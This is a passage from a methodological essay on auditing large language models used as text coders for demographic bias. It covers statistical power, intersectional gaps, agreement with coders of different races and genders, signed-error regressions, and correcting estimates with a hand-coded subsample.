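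One regression comparing groups of coders has 219,359 observations. If the ETS study had been that large, with proportionally more people and teams, the standard error of its gender coefficient would have been about 0.012, and the same estimate of 0.056 would have been highly significant. An abstract might then have reported gender bias in the model's coding, based on a gap of about one percentage point.

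Hao and colleagues warn that very small group differences may become significant as samples grow. For test scores, Madnani and colleagues suggest the more useful criterion that organisations must investigate differences large enough to have practical consequences.

Comparing the interval with a margin solves the problem in both large and small samples. In the enlarged ETS study, the 90% interval would run from about 0.04 to 0.08, which excludes zero but lies within a margin of ±0.10. The analyst could therefore report a real difference that is too small to matter.

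Another approach is to ignore any gap below a certain size, but this has a drawback when the estimates are imprecise. ACT simulated DIF analyses and found that when an analysis flags only about 5% of questions, many of the flags could be false alarms. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the questions that do have DIF. An auditor can keep this trade-off visible by reporting the whole interval instead of a single verdict.

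### Why the gender result says nothing about race

A non-significant gender effect does not show that the model codes fairly in general, because a comparison between women and men averages over racial groups and can miss a racial gap. Suppose a model agrees with the human coders on 80% of messages by White writers and 65% of messages by Black writers, regardless of gender. If a fifth of the messages in each gender group are by Black writers and the rest are by White writers, the agreement rate is 77% for both women and men, so there is no gender gap despite the 15-point racial gap.

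Gender and racial gaps in agreement may also have different causes. Hao and colleagues mention that a model might handle some groups' messages less well because of dialect, culturally specific communication styles and gendered conversational patterns. A model could handle differences between women's and men's conversational styles well and still misinterpret a dialect that was rare in its training data.

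Separate results for gender and race also don't show how well the model codes messages from a subgroup such as Black women. If agreement were unusually low for Black women and unusually high for Black men, the two could cancel out in the race comparison. The gender comparison would change little because White participants wrote most of the messages. Hao and colleagues fitted separate regressions for gender and race, so their coefficients can't reveal such a pattern. A regression that combined gender and race would have had little power to detect it with only 35 Black participants.

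To estimate the Black–White gap as precisely as the gender gap, the study would have needed roughly four times as many Black participants.

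## Agreement with coders of different genders and races

The ETS audit can't show whether the model agrees as closely with female coders as with male ones, because only two people coded the messages. Most data sets with enough coders from each group come from research on offensive language, where a coder's group is especially likely to affect the coding. People may disagree about whether a joke is offensive even when they both understand it, whereas coders who disagree about whether a message elicits information can go back to the codebook.

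### Siding with a group when no single label is correct

Suppose 80% of women and 40% of men find a joke offensive. A model that labels it offensive agrees with more of the women, while one that labels it inoffensive agrees with 60% of the men and only 20% of the women. Each label matches the majority view of one gender, and neither is simply a mistake.

An LLM annotator normally gives one label per text, so when two groups label a text differently, it can't agree with both. *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (Sun, Pei and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests whether a model's labels are closer to one group's than to another's across many texts. If they are, a website that removed comments based on such labels would remove what one group finds offensive and leave up some of what another group does.

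A model can agree less with one group because that group's members disagree more with one another, even if the model isn't biased against them. A label can match at most half of a group that is evenly divided about a text, but it can match 90% of a group that is split nine to one. As with writers, the comparison therefore needs a baseline for how much each group's members agree with one another.

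When about 80% of the coders are White, as in three of the data sets discussed below, the majority label mostly reflects how White coders read the texts. A model could therefore match that label very well and still disagree with most Black coders wherever the two groups differ.

### Conflicting findings before 2025

Early studies differed on which group the models matched best. Santy and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4's hate speech labels were closest to those of Asian American coders. In the same year, Sun and colleagues reported that several models' ratings were closest to those of White people and women on POPQUORN, a data set of offensiveness and politeness ratings from a representative sample of US adults. Schäfer and colleagues used the same data in 2024 and found closer agreement with White coders, but not with women.

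Sun and colleagues' 2025 paper extends their comparison to nine models. All nine gave politeness and offensiveness ratings closer to those of White coders than to those of Black or Asian coders. Most were also closer to women than to men on politeness, but only one showed a significant gender difference on offensiveness.

*Annotation alignment*, by Movva, Koh and Pierson, compared GPT-4's safety ratings with human ratings of 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by 112 people from ten combinations of race and gender. GPT-4's ratings correlated at 0.59 with the average human rating, compared with 0.51 for the median human coder. But the researchers concluded that they would need larger data sets to tell whether GPT-4 agreed with some groups more than others.

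In an OpenAI study, *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) gave a chatbot the same request under different user names and asked GPT-4o whether the differences between the replies reflected a harmful stereotype. For female and male names, GPT-4o's ratings of 50 pairs of replies correlated at 0.86 with the average human rating, with similar results for male and female raters. The correlations were lower for names associated with different races: 0.75 for Asian and White names, 0.67 for Black and White names, and 0.34 for Hispanic and White names.

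Each racial comparison used equal numbers of human raters from the two groups. But the published correlations use the average of all their ratings, so they show that GPT-4o was worse at judging racial stereotypes, not whether it agreed more with one group of raters. Noisy human ratings don't fully explain GPT-4o's correlation of 0.34, since a Llama model reached 0.69 on the same comparison.

### One gap in all five data sets

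The conflicting results could come from differences between data sets. Alipour, Sen and colleagues tested this in *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (2025) by comparing ratings from three LLMs with about 220,000 human ratings from five data sets on offensive language and hate speech. They asked each model the same question as the human coders, without telling it anything about the coders. For each group of coders, they averaged the ratings of each text and calculated the correlation between these averages and the model's ratings. The table shows the results for GPT-4o mini.

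| Data set | Human ratings | Men | Women | Black coders | White coders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators with Attitudes | 3,349 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 90,174 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| NLPositionality | 4,417 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| POPQUORN (offensiveness) | 12,088 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Social Bias Inference | 109,349 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.59 |

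Correlations were lower for Black than for White coders in all 15 combinations of the three models and five data sets, and the difference was statistically significant in 14. No other difference appeared in all five data sets, but Annotators with Attitudes has only Black and White coders, so other racial groups could be compared in at most four. GPT-4o mini's correlation was significantly lower for Asian than for White coders in three of the other four data sets.

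Correlations were higher for women in four data sets and for men in the fifth. With GPT-4o mini, the gender difference was significant only in the two largest data sets, with higher correlations for women in one and for men in the other.

Part of the Black–White gap may come from the number of coders rather than their views. POPQUORN has about eight ratings per comment. Judging by the groups' overall shares, roughly one of these is from a Black coder and six are from White coders. Individual quirks partly cancel out in an average of six ratings but not in a single rating, so a model will tend to correlate more strongly with the White coders' average.

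This effect can be large. Suppose the model tracks the typical opinion of both groups equally well, with a correlation of 0.75, and the ratings of any two coders from the same group correlate at 0.4. The model's correlation would then be 0.67 with the average of six coders but only 0.47 with a single coder. Sun and colleagues' results have the same weakness because their study measures the distance between the model's rating and each group's average.

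Alipour and colleagues' results partly fit this explanation. The gap is widest in POPQUORN and NLPositionality, where the averages for White coders include many more people than the averages for Black coders. When the researchers used each group's majority label instead of its average, the gap in POPQUORN fell from 0.25 to 0.13, and only six of the 15 combinations remained significant at the 5% level.

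But the number of coders can't explain all the differences between groups. Hispanic coders are also a small minority in the Social Bias Inference data, yet GPT-4o mini's correlation with their ratings was 0.61, slightly higher than for White coders and much higher than for Black coders. An analyst could largely remove the effect of coder numbers by drawing the same number of coders from each group for every text.

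### Predicting a match with an individual coder

Alipour and colleagues also ran a logistic regression on the individual ratings, which avoids averages. The outcome is 1 if the model gave exactly the same rating as the human coder, which happened about 60% of the time. The basic regression includes the coder's gender and race and the data set. The fuller one adds three possible confounders, which are factors that could create or hide a group difference:

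- Difficulty is how widely the human ratings of the text vary.
- Sensitivity is how offensive the coder found the text compared with the other people who rated it.
- Within-group agreement is how close the coder's rating is to the average for coders of the same gender and, separately, of the same race.

It also includes the coder's own rating, in case the model tends to call texts offensive in general. These are the coefficients for GPT-4o mini, in log-odds:

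| | Basic regression | Fuller regression |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | −0.021 | −0.036 |
| Asian, compared with White | −0.175 | −0.127 |
| Black, compared with White | −0.071 | −0.118 |
| Hispanic, compared with White | +0.049 | −0.045 (not significant) |
| Pseudo-R² | 0.015 | 0.213 |

Pseudo-R², which measures how much better a regression fits than one with no predictors, rises from 0.015 to 0.213 in the fuller regression, and Alipour and colleagues conclude that the confounders account for more of the variation in agreement than demographics do. This is true, but the contrast is partly a result of the method. The coder's own rating, which has the largest coefficient in the fuller regression, contributes to the rise. Some of the effect of difficulty is also arithmetic, because if five coders split three to two on a yes/no label, no model can match more than three of them.

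Group differences can be important even when the pseudo-R² is low. For example, if a model matched 65% of one group's ratings and 55% of an equally large second group's, group membership would explain only about 1% of the variation in agreement.

The gaps in these data are smaller than that. If GPT-4o mini matched White coders 60% of the time, the basic coefficients mean that it matched Black coders about 2 percentage points less often and Asian coders about 4. The correlations, however, had suggested that the model matched Black coders worst.

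Adjusting for the confounders made the Black coefficient larger, so they don't explain the gap. But some of the increase probably arises because a logistic regression coefficient can grow when a variable that predicts agreement is added, even if that variable isn't a confounder. Suppose an LLM agrees with one group of coders on 90% of easy texts and 50% of hard ones, and with another group on 80% and 31%. The difference is about 0.81 in log-odds for both kinds of text. If both groups code equal numbers of easy and hard texts, the overall rates are 70% and 55%, a difference of 0.63 in log-odds. Adding difficulty to the regression would therefore raise the coefficient from 0.63 to 0.81. In Alipour and colleagues' regression, the coefficients for the data sets also grew, by between 25% and 44%. The Black coefficient grew by 66%, so this effect may not account for all of its increase.

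The result also varies between models. The Black coefficient more than doubled for Solar, an open-source model, but for Gemini 1.5 Flash it shrank and was no longer significant. The researchers tested three more models on two of the data sets. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched Black coders less often than White coders, both before and after adjustment. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B matched Black coders more often than White coders before adjustment, even though their correlations were lower for Black coders. Neither model showed a significant difference after adjustment.

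The significance tests also call for some caution because the regression treats all 219,359 ratings as independent. Only 280 people supplied the 109,349 ratings in the Social Bias Inference data, an average of about 390 each. About 4% of the coding in that data set came from Black coders. If they were also 4% of the people, there were only about 11 of them, and one or two unusual coders could noticeably shift the result. Resampling people rather than individual ratings, as in the bootstrap for the ETS chats, would show how much the result depends on a few coders.

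### Why women score higher on one measure and lower on the other

GPT-4o mini's ratings correlated more strongly with women's ratings than with men's in four of the five data sets, but in the pooled regression they matched women's ratings exactly slightly less often than men's. These two results can both be true.

First, the table of correlations shows each data set separately, while the regression pools them and weights every rating equally. Half of all the ratings come from the one data set with higher correlations for men. If the gender coefficient were −0.07 there and +0.03 in each of the others, the pooled coefficient would be about −0.02, close to the actual one. The regression's adjustment for data sets doesn't prevent this, because it lets the overall level of agreement differ between data sets but assumes the same gender gap in all of them.

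Second, correlation and exact agreement measure different things. If a coder's ratings are always one point above the model's, the two sets of ratings correlate perfectly but never agree. Women's ratings could therefore correlate more strongly with the model's than men's do, even if fewer of them match exactly.

The pooled gap is only about half a percentage point, and for Solar it favoured women before adjustment. An interaction between gender and data set would show whether the gap varies across data sets.

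### A more reassuring study

Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) initially reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*. They used four data sets: toxicity ratings from NLPositionality, offensiveness and politeness ratings from POPQUORN, and toxicity ratings of comments by Wikipedia editors. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash each labelled every text three times, with a differently worded prompt each time, giving nine labels per text and 75,223 in total.

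The researchers then ran regressions to predict whether a model's label matched each human coder's. The predictors included the coder's gender, race and education, the prompt, and how much the human coders disagreed about the text. The researchers measured this disagreement with entropy, which is zero when all the coders choose the same label and highest when they are evenly split among the possible labels. Entropy was by far the strongest predictor. The choice of model and prompt also mattered, but less consistently.

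The demographic differences changed direction between data sets. The models agreed more with White coders on both POPQUORN tasks and more with men on Wikipedia comments, but less with both groups on NLPositionality. Within each data set, the three models' differences were mostly in the same direction.

Brown and colleagues report that the "probabilities" of agreeing with a demographic group ranged from 0.46 to 0.55, and conclude that even in the most biased result, a model was only about 5% more likely to agree with one group. These figures are not agreement rates, though they are easy to misread that way. Agreement rates would be unlikely to all fall so close to 0.5, since some tasks had two possible labels and others had five.

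The values are more likely to be regression coefficients converted into probabilities. The paper doesn't give a formula, but the caption of the relevant figure describes the same results as both coefficients and probabilities. With this conversion, a coefficient of zero becomes 0.5. A value of 0.55 corresponds to a coefficient of ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20, so the odds of agreement are about 22% higher for one group than for the other. A value of 0.46 corresponds to a coefficient of −0.16, or odds about 15% lower.

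If agreement with the comparison group is 60%, 22% higher odds correspond to agreement of about 65%, and 15% lower odds to about 56%. The largest gaps are therefore probably a modest four or five percentage points, but they would only just fit within an equivalence margin of 0.20 in log-odds.

The apparent conflict with Alipour and colleagues over NLPositionality may come partly from how the two studies grouped coders. Brown and colleagues compared White coders with everyone else. Alipour and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini's correlation on this data set was 0.65 for Asian coders, 0.59 for Hispanic coders and 0.41 for Black coders, so a single non-White category could hide low agreement with Black coders. The studies also asked the models different questions (whether a text was toxic, or whether it was hate speech) and used different numbers of coders. The Wikipedia data don't record race,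 so Brown and colleagues could test for racial differences in only three of their four data sets.

The first version of their paper said that under-representing particular groups was not a substantial concern when using LLMs to label data. The second version is more cautious: it still finds no consistent bias across data sets, but concludes that researchers need to check fairness in the context where they will use the labels, taking difficulty into account, and that changing the model won't solve the problem by itself.

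The second conclusion fits the evidence better. Brown and colleagues see the similar results across models as a sign that the differences come from the coders and texts rather than the LLMs. But models trained on similar material could also share a bias that shows up only with some kinds of text. Either way, a researcher whose labels favour one group can't count on another model to correct them. Gaps that run in opposite directions across the data sets also don't help a researcher who uses only one of them.

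### Whether to adjust for difficulty

Both studies adjust for the difficulty of the texts, for much the same reason as in comparisons of writers. Most coders rate only some of the texts, so if Black coders happened to receive more of the ambiguous ones, a model would match them less often even if its labels weren't biased toward any group's judgments.

Both studies measure difficulty by how much the coders disagree, but coders may disagree because they belong to different groups. Adjusting for difficulty can then remove part of the difference that the analyst wants to measure.

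In an invented example, three White coders rate each of 100 posts, and one Black coder and two White coders rate each of another 100. One White coder disagrees with the model on ten posts in the first set, and all the White coders' other labels match the model's. The Black coder reads 30 posts in the second set differently and so disagrees with the model on them. Overall, the model matches 98% of the White coders' labels and 70% of the Black coder's, a gap of 28 points.

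Suppose an analyst classifies the 40 posts with any disagreement as hard and the other 160 as easy. On easy posts, the model matches every coder. On hard posts, it matches 89% of the White coders' labels and none of the Black coder's. If the analyst weights both groups' results to the same mix of 80% easy and 20% hard posts, agreement is about 98% for White coders and 80% for the Black coder. This adjustment shrinks the gap from 28 to 18 points, even though none of the original gap came from uneven assignment. Thirty of the 40 hard posts are classified as hard only because a Black coder rated them.

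One remedy is to measure each text's difficulty for a coder using only the other coders' labels, as Nakamura and colleagues did. In the example, the two White coders always agree on the posts they share with the Black coder, so this measure rates all of those posts as easy for the Black coder, and the full gap remains. But the method requires at least three coders per text, and the two largest data sets in Alipour and colleagues' study average fewer than 2.5 coders per text.

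Adjusting for sensitivity is harder to justify. Alipour and colleagues do it because some people find more texts offensive than others do, regardless of their group. Other research supports the view that individuals vary a great deal. Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, found that coders' demographics explained only about 8% of the variation in labels of sexist tweets. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained LLMs to predict people's ratings and found that the models mainly learned the habits of individual coders rather than patterns shared by demographic groups.

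But if women as a group find certain texts more offensive than men do, sensitivity is part of the gender difference. Adjusting for it shows whether the model matches women as often as equally strict men. Someone who wants to know whose judgements the labels represent needs the comparison without adjustment for sensitivity or within-group agreement. Within-group agreement is more useful as a baseline to report alongside the gap.

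Adjusting for difficulty doesn't seem to have hidden much in these two studies. Brown and colleagues repeated their regressions without entropy and got largely the same results. In Alipour and colleagues' study, the Black coefficient grew for two of the three main models when they added confounders, but they added them all at once, so their results don't show the effect of difficulty alone.

Future studies could avoid much of the dispute by having coders from every group rate the same texts, so that uneven assignment can't give one group harder texts than another. The safety ratings that Movva and colleagues used have this design, but they cover only 350 conversations, too few to settle whether GPT-4 agreed with some groups more than others.

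## Equal agreement with unequal errors

An agreement rate counts every mismatch between the model and the human coder the same way, whether the model missed a category or wrongly applied it. But researchers often use the labels to estimate how common a category is in each group of writers, and then the direction of the errors matters. Misses make the category look rarer than it is, and wrong additions make it look more common. If a model mostly misses the category in one group's messages and mostly over-applies it in another's, it can agree with the human coder equally often for both groups and still produce a difference between them that isn't in the human labels. Researchers call errors differential when their rate or direction depends on the group.

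### Two groups with 90% agreement

Suppose women and men each write 1,000 messages, and the human coder decides that 300 in each group acknowledge a teammate. Among the women's messages, the model finds all 300 but also labels 100 others as acknowledgments (false positives). Among the men's messages, it misses 100 of the 300 (false negatives) and has no false positives.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
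| Human coder: acknowledging | 300 | 300 |
| False positives | 100 | 0 |
| False negatives | 0 | 100 |
| Model: acknowledging | 400 | 200 |
| Agreement rate | 90% | 90% |

By the human coder's labels, women and men acknowledge their teammates equally often. A researcher with only the model's labels would report rates of 40% for women and 20% for men, and conclude that women do it twice as often. Yet a regression of human-model agreement on gender would give a coefficient of exactly zero. Cohen's kappa is 0.78 for women and 0.74 for men, a difference that an auditor might well accept.

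A short formula shows how this happens. Let *p* be the true rate, meaning the share of a group's texts that belong in the category. Let *f* be the false positive rate, the share of texts outside the category that the model puts in it, and *m* the false negative rate, the share of texts in the category that the model misses. Then:

estimated rate = *p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

The first term is the share of texts that the model correctly flags, and the second is the share it wrongly flags. For women, *m* is zero and *f* is 100/700, so the estimated rate is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.143 = 0.40. For men, *f* is zero and *m* is 100/300, so the estimated rate is 0.30 × 0.667 = 0.20.

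Subtracting the true rate gives the bias, which can be set beside the agreement rate:

bias = (1 − *p*)*f* − *pm*

agreement rate = 1 − [(1 − *p*)*f* + *pm*]

Agreement depends on the sum of false positives and false negatives, as shares of all the group's texts, and bias depends on the difference between them. The agreement rate therefore only limits how large the bias can be. With 90% agreement in each group, each estimated rate can be up to 10 points too high or too low, so the estimated gap between the groups can be wrong by up to 20 points, as it is here. To be sure from agreement alone that the gap is accurate to within 3 points, a researcher would need 98.5% agreement in both groups.

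In the ETS chats, the model agreed with the expert on roughly 77% of messages by each gender. Disagreements on the other 23% could produce a large error in an estimate of how much more often women elicit information than men. The actual error is probably much smaller, since mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out, but its size can't be determined from the agreement rates.

If the errors are not differential, meaning that *f* and *m* are the same for both groups, the formula gives an estimated gap equal to the true gap multiplied by (1 − *f* − *m*). With a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20%, true rates of 50% and 30% become 45% and 31%, so a gap of 20 points shrinks to 14. Errors of this kind shrink a real difference but can't create one, and they can reverse one only if *f* and *m* add up to more than 100%.

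### Regressing the signed error on group

The direct test for this problem replaces the agreement outcome with a signed error, the model's label minus the human coder's. If 1 means that a text is in the category and 0 that it isn't, the signed error is +1 for a false positive, −1 for a false negative and 0 when the labels match. The analyst then fits a linear regression:

signed error = *a* + *b* · group

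The intercept, *a*, is the bias in the reference group's estimated rate. The coefficient *b* is how much the model adds to the gap between the groups. In the example, with men as the reference group, *a* is −0.10 and *b* is 0.20. An equivalence margin is easier to choose for these coefficients than for log-odds of agreement because they are in percentage points of the quantity the researcher wants to report.

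For essay scores, Williamson and colleagues recommend checking the mean difference, which is the average signed error. Hao and colleagues dropped this check for unordered categories, but it can still be used on one category at a time, because each category is a yes/no variable whose average is the share of texts in that category.

With five categories, this requires five regressions, one per category. If the model labels a message "eliciting" when the human coders labeled it "acknowledging", the signed error is −1 in the "acknowledging" regression and +1 in the "eliciting" regression. So if the model assigns too many of a group's messages to one category, it must assign too few to others. The analyst should correct for the number of tests and resample whole teams and people, as in the bootstrap for the kappas.

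The next table compares what the two regressions detect in four invented cases, each with 1,000 texts per group.

| Women: false positives / false negatives | Men: false positives / false negatives | Women's agreement minus men's | Women's signed error minus men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 | 0 points | +20 points |
| 50 / 50 | 10 / 10 | −8 points | 0 points |
| 100 / 0 | 20 / 0 | −8 points | +8 points |
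| 80 / 20 | 80 / 20 | 0 points | 0 points |

Only the signed-error regression detects the problem in the first row, and only the agreement regression detects the one in the second. In the second row, the overall rates are right for both groups, but the labels on individual messages are much less reliable for women. That would matter for a test that scores each person, or for a study of why some women acknowledge their teammates more than others. An audit therefore needs both regressions, though both can miss gaps that run in opposite directions in different tasks.

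A nonzero *b* doesn't necessarily mean that the model handles one group's language worse. In the earlier example of equal error rates, the model's estimate was 5 points too low for the group with a true rate of 50% and 1 point too high for the group with a true rate of 30%. The test would correctly report that the estimated gap is off by 6 points, but the cause is the groups' different base rates. To separate the effect of base rates from that of unequal error rates, the analyst can repeat the regression on only the texts the human coder put in the category, which compares the false negative rates, and then on only the other texts, which compares the false positive rates.

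The test needs a fairly large hand-coded sample. Suppose the model mislabels 10% of texts in each group, with errors evenly split between the two directions. Even if the estimated difference were zero, the analyst would need about 600 independent texts per group for the 90% interval to fit within a margin of 3 points.

A model can agree equally often with two groups of coders but err in opposite directions. Suppose it marks 300 of 1,000 comments as offensive, while a woman marks those 300 and another 100, and a man marks only 200 of the 300. The model agrees with each of them on 90% of the comments, but its average signed error is −10 points against her labels and +10 against his, so it is more lenient than she is and stricter than he is. The difference between the two errors doesn't depend on the model, because subtracting one from the other cancels out its labels and leaves only the difference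 between the coders. When both groups have coded the same texts, each group's own signed error is therefore the useful result, since it shows whether the model is stricter or more lenient than that group.

### Interviews with refugees and their hosts

Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, tested whether errors depended on who was speaking. They used interviews with Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh and their Bangladeshi hosts about their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists had coded 789 of the 2,407 interviews answer by answer. The study used 19 of their codes, such as religious aspirations, low educational ambition and reliance on God.

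The researchers gave three LLMs (the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT and two versions of Meta's Llama 2) a definition and four worked examples for each code. For comparison, they trained a small conventional classifier for each code on the sociologists' labels, a method they call iQual.

ChatGPT matched the sociologists on 91% of decisions, and the small classifiers matched them on 97%. But many of the codes were rare, and the LLMs assigned most of them too often. Secular aspirations came up about three times as often as religious ones in ChatGPT's coding, compared with about 1.2 times as often in the sociologists' coding.

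The researchers then regressed each model's signed errors on about a dozen traits, including refugee status, sex, age, education, income and experience of trauma. An F-test of whether these traits jointly explain the errors better than chance would was significant at the 5% level for 10 of the 19 codes with ChatGPT, eight with each Llama model and one with the small classifiers. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 19 tests. After the simplest correction for multiple tests, six of ChatGPT's ten results would still be significant, as would the one for the small classifiers.

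The individual coefficients show which traits matter, which the F-test doesn't. ChatGPT's error varied significantly with the sex of the household head for four codes, by about 2 to 4 percentage points. The difference had the opposite sign for one of the four, so an average over all the codes would have hidden part of it.

Differences in ChatGPT's error, each less than 2 percentage points, were enough to change two conclusions. In the sociologists' labels, refugees expressed low educational ambitions for their children significantly more often than hosts did. In ChatGPT's labels, the difference was reversed and not significant. ChatGPT's labels also suggested that parents were more likely to have low educational ambitions for boys, which the sociologists' labels did not support. When Ashwin and colleagues used the small classifiers to extend the coding to more interviews, they found a marginally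 significant effect in the opposite direction.

The comparison disadvantaged the LLMs in some ways. They were given machine translations into English and four examples per code, while the small classifiers were trained on hundreds of interviews coded by the same sociologists whose labels were used to judge accuracy. The LLMs are also several generations old, and current ones would probably make fewer errors. In the journal version, Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2025) also cover Llama 3 and are slightly more cautious. They write that training a small model "may be preferable" to using an LLM, while the 2023 version called this "probably preferable". Newer models still need to be tested, because a more accurate model can still make most of its remaining errors in different directions for different groups.

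### Whether the conclusions change

*High Agreement, Different Stories* (Soria, 2026) compared eight LLMs with human coders on 3,200 open-ended answers from the UC Berkeley Social Networks Study. Coders could assign each answer to several categories. The models agreed with the human consensus on 82–97% of decisions, depending on the category, but even the best model reproduced the full set of human labels for fewer than 60% of answers.

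These figures are compatible because each answer required about six decisions, for a total of just over 19,000 in the study. A model that was right 90% of the time on each of six independent decisions would get all six right for only 53% of answers.

The models also erred mostly by assigning too many categories. They assigned 67% more per answer than the human coders did, especially where a category required more interpretation. Over-assigning a category can change how groups compare even if the model does it at the same rate for everyone. Suppose human coders find a theme in 10% of one group's answers and 30% of another's, and a model assigns the theme to all of these answers and to 10% of the remaining answers in each group. The model's rates are then 19% and 37%. The gap shrinks only from 20 to 18 percentage points, but the theme now appears about twice as common in the second group instead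 of three times as common.

Soria also found lower agreement for some demographic groups. The length, clarity and unusualness of the answers explained part of these gaps, but some remained after adjusting for them. For the best models, about 80% of demographic patterns went in the same direction as in the human labels.

Guessing would get half the directions right. Some of the 20% that were reversed may be differences close to zero in the human labels, whose direction was uncertain anyway, and these would do little harm. But a researcher who has only the model's labels can't tell which patterns are reversed. The measure also covers only direction, so a gap that shrinks from 20 points to 5 counts as a success. Soria concludes that over-assignment can lead researchers to report patterns about specific groups that the human labels don't support, although the models preserved the overall ranking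 of themes fairly well. The models did best on questions about concrete behaviour, such as why people had moved.

Hudde and Taflinger (2026), in *A Golden Era for Open-Ended Questions?*, reached a more favourable result with a different test. They asked 1,419 Americans aged 20 to 33 why they would or wouldn't date a supporter of the other party, and coded the answers themselves using 15 codes. Two student assistants and eight LLMs then coded the same answers. The students had kappas of 0.65 and 0.66 against the researchers' labels, and the best model, Claude 4.5 Opus, had a kappa of 0.72.

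The same survey included an experiment in which people rated fictional dating profiles, some of which showed the person's politics. Hudde and Taflinger used the coded answers to sort 1,060 partisans into four groups: unwilling to date across party lines, willing under some conditions, willing, and other. They then estimated how much a political mismatch lowered each group's interest in a profile. It lowered interest strongly among people coded as unwilling and hardly at all among those coded as willing. The estimates were almost identical whether the researchers, the students or the LLMs had done the coding, even for LLMs with middling kappas.

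The match is close partly because the test used four broad groups, so confusing two reasons for being unwilling had no effect. Moderate errors also have little effect on the experiment's results. Suppose a mismatch lowers unwilling people's ratings by 0.8 points and doesn't affect willing people. If a tenth of those whom a model codes as unwilling are really willing, the estimated drop is 0.72 instead of 0.8, and the conclusion is the same.

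If a tenth of the labels are wrong, a comparison of how often women and men give a certain reason can show a large gap where none exists, as in the example of the two groups of 1,000 messages. Hudde and Taflinger used the codes to predict people's behaviour and didn't compare them across genders or racial groups. Their result therefore supports using LLM labels to sort respondents into broad types, and it doesn't conflict with the findings of Soria and of Ashwin and colleagues about differences between groups.

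### Correcting the estimates with a hand-coded subsample

A researcher who finds differential error can still use the model's labels. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) presents a correction called design-based supervised learning. The researcher has the model label every text, has people code a random subsample, and uses the model's errors in that subsample to correct the estimates for the whole collection.

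The method gives each text a corrected value:

corrected value = *g* + (*R* / *π*) × (*Y* − *g*)

Here *g* is a prediction of the human label, in the simplest case the LLM's label. *Y* is the human label, *R* is 1 if a person coded the text and 0 if not, and *π* is the probability of choosing that text for hand-coding. Texts that nobody hand-coded keep the value *g*. For hand-coded texts, the formula adds the error, *Y* − *g*, multiplied by 1/*π* so that it also accounts for errors in the texts that nobody checked.

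In the example of women's and men's messages, suppose people code a random 200 of the 1,000 messages in each group, so *π* is 0.2. The women's subsample will include about 20 of the 100 false positives. Each one lowers the total by 1/0.2 = 5, so the corrected total is 400 − 20 × 5 = 300. The men's subsample will include about 20 false negatives, each of which raises the total by 5, so the corrected total is 200 + 20 × 5 = 300. Both estimated rates are now 30%, which removes the false gap between the groups.

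Replacing the model's label with the human one wherever a person has coded the text doesn't achieve this. It would correct 20 errors in each group and leave 80, giving rates of 38% and 22%. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a study of the risks of using LLM labels in statistical analysis, describes this approach as a way to reduce variance that can still leave bias from the model's errors.

The corrected rates are estimates, since a subsample might happen to contain 15 or 25 of the 100 errors. For each group of 1,000 messages, the 95% interval would extend roughly 4 points either side of the estimate. The 200 hand-coded messages alone would also give an unbiased estimate, but the interval would be about 6 points either side. The LLM's labels therefore add information even though they are badly biased.

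In the full method, *g* comes from a statistical model that predicts the human label from the LLM's label and other information, such as the writer's group. Each text gets its prediction from a model trained on other texts. Poor predictions widen the intervals but don't bias the estimates in large samples, because *R*/*π* equals 1 on average, so *g* cancels out of the formula and leaves *Y*.

In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, the uncorrected labels were 90% accurate, but 95% confidence intervals from a regression contained the true value only 40% of the time. On a real set of 500 texts about misinformation, an LLM was 78% accurate, and the rate estimated directly from its labels was off by 9 points. With 100 hand-coded texts, the correction removed almost all of this bias, and the typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 with the hand-coded texts alone. On a toxicity data set,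 where the LLM was only 57% accurate, the correction also removed the bias, but adding the LLM's labels reduced the typical error only from 5.0 points to 4.9.

The main assumption is that every text has a known, nonzero probability of being selected for hand-coding. The probabilities don't have to be equal, which helps when one group is small. In data like the ETS chats, a researcher could hand-code half of the messages by Black participants and a tenth of those by White participants, as long as the formula uses the right *π* for each message. But the guarantee fails if researchers code only the texts that are easy to reach, or leave out those that seem too ambiguous.

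The correction also applies only to the collection from which the researcher drew the subsample. A testing organisation that estimated the errors on this year's chats couldn't assume the same errors next year, when the test takers or the task might have changed. The method corrects averages and regression coefficients, not individual labels, so it can't correct one person's test score. A false positive in the subsample above gets a corrected value of 1 + 5 × (0 − 1) = −4, which makes sense as part of a total but not as a description of one message.

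Finally, the human labels have to be right. Chew and Williams (2026) point out in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* that noise or bias in these labels carries over into the corrected estimates.

The same random subsample can be used for both the signed-error test and the correction, but it seems best to apply the correction whatever the test shows. With 200 hand-coded messages per group and 10% errors, the 95% interval for the difference in signed error extends about 6 percentage points either side of the estimate, so the test could easily miss a bias of 4 points. If it did, a researcher who corrected the estimates only after a significant result would publish a gap that was wrong by 4 points, with a confidence interval that ignored the bias.

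## When the human coders share the model's bias

An audit judges the model against human coders, and a correction based on a hand-coded subsample treats their labels as the truth. Concluding from either that a model codes every group's texts equally well takes an argument with two premises:

1. The model agrees with the human coders equally often for each group of writers.
2. The human labels are equally valid for each group, meaning that they capture what the codebook defines as accurately in one group's texts as in another's.
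3. Therefore, the model's labels are equally valid for each group.

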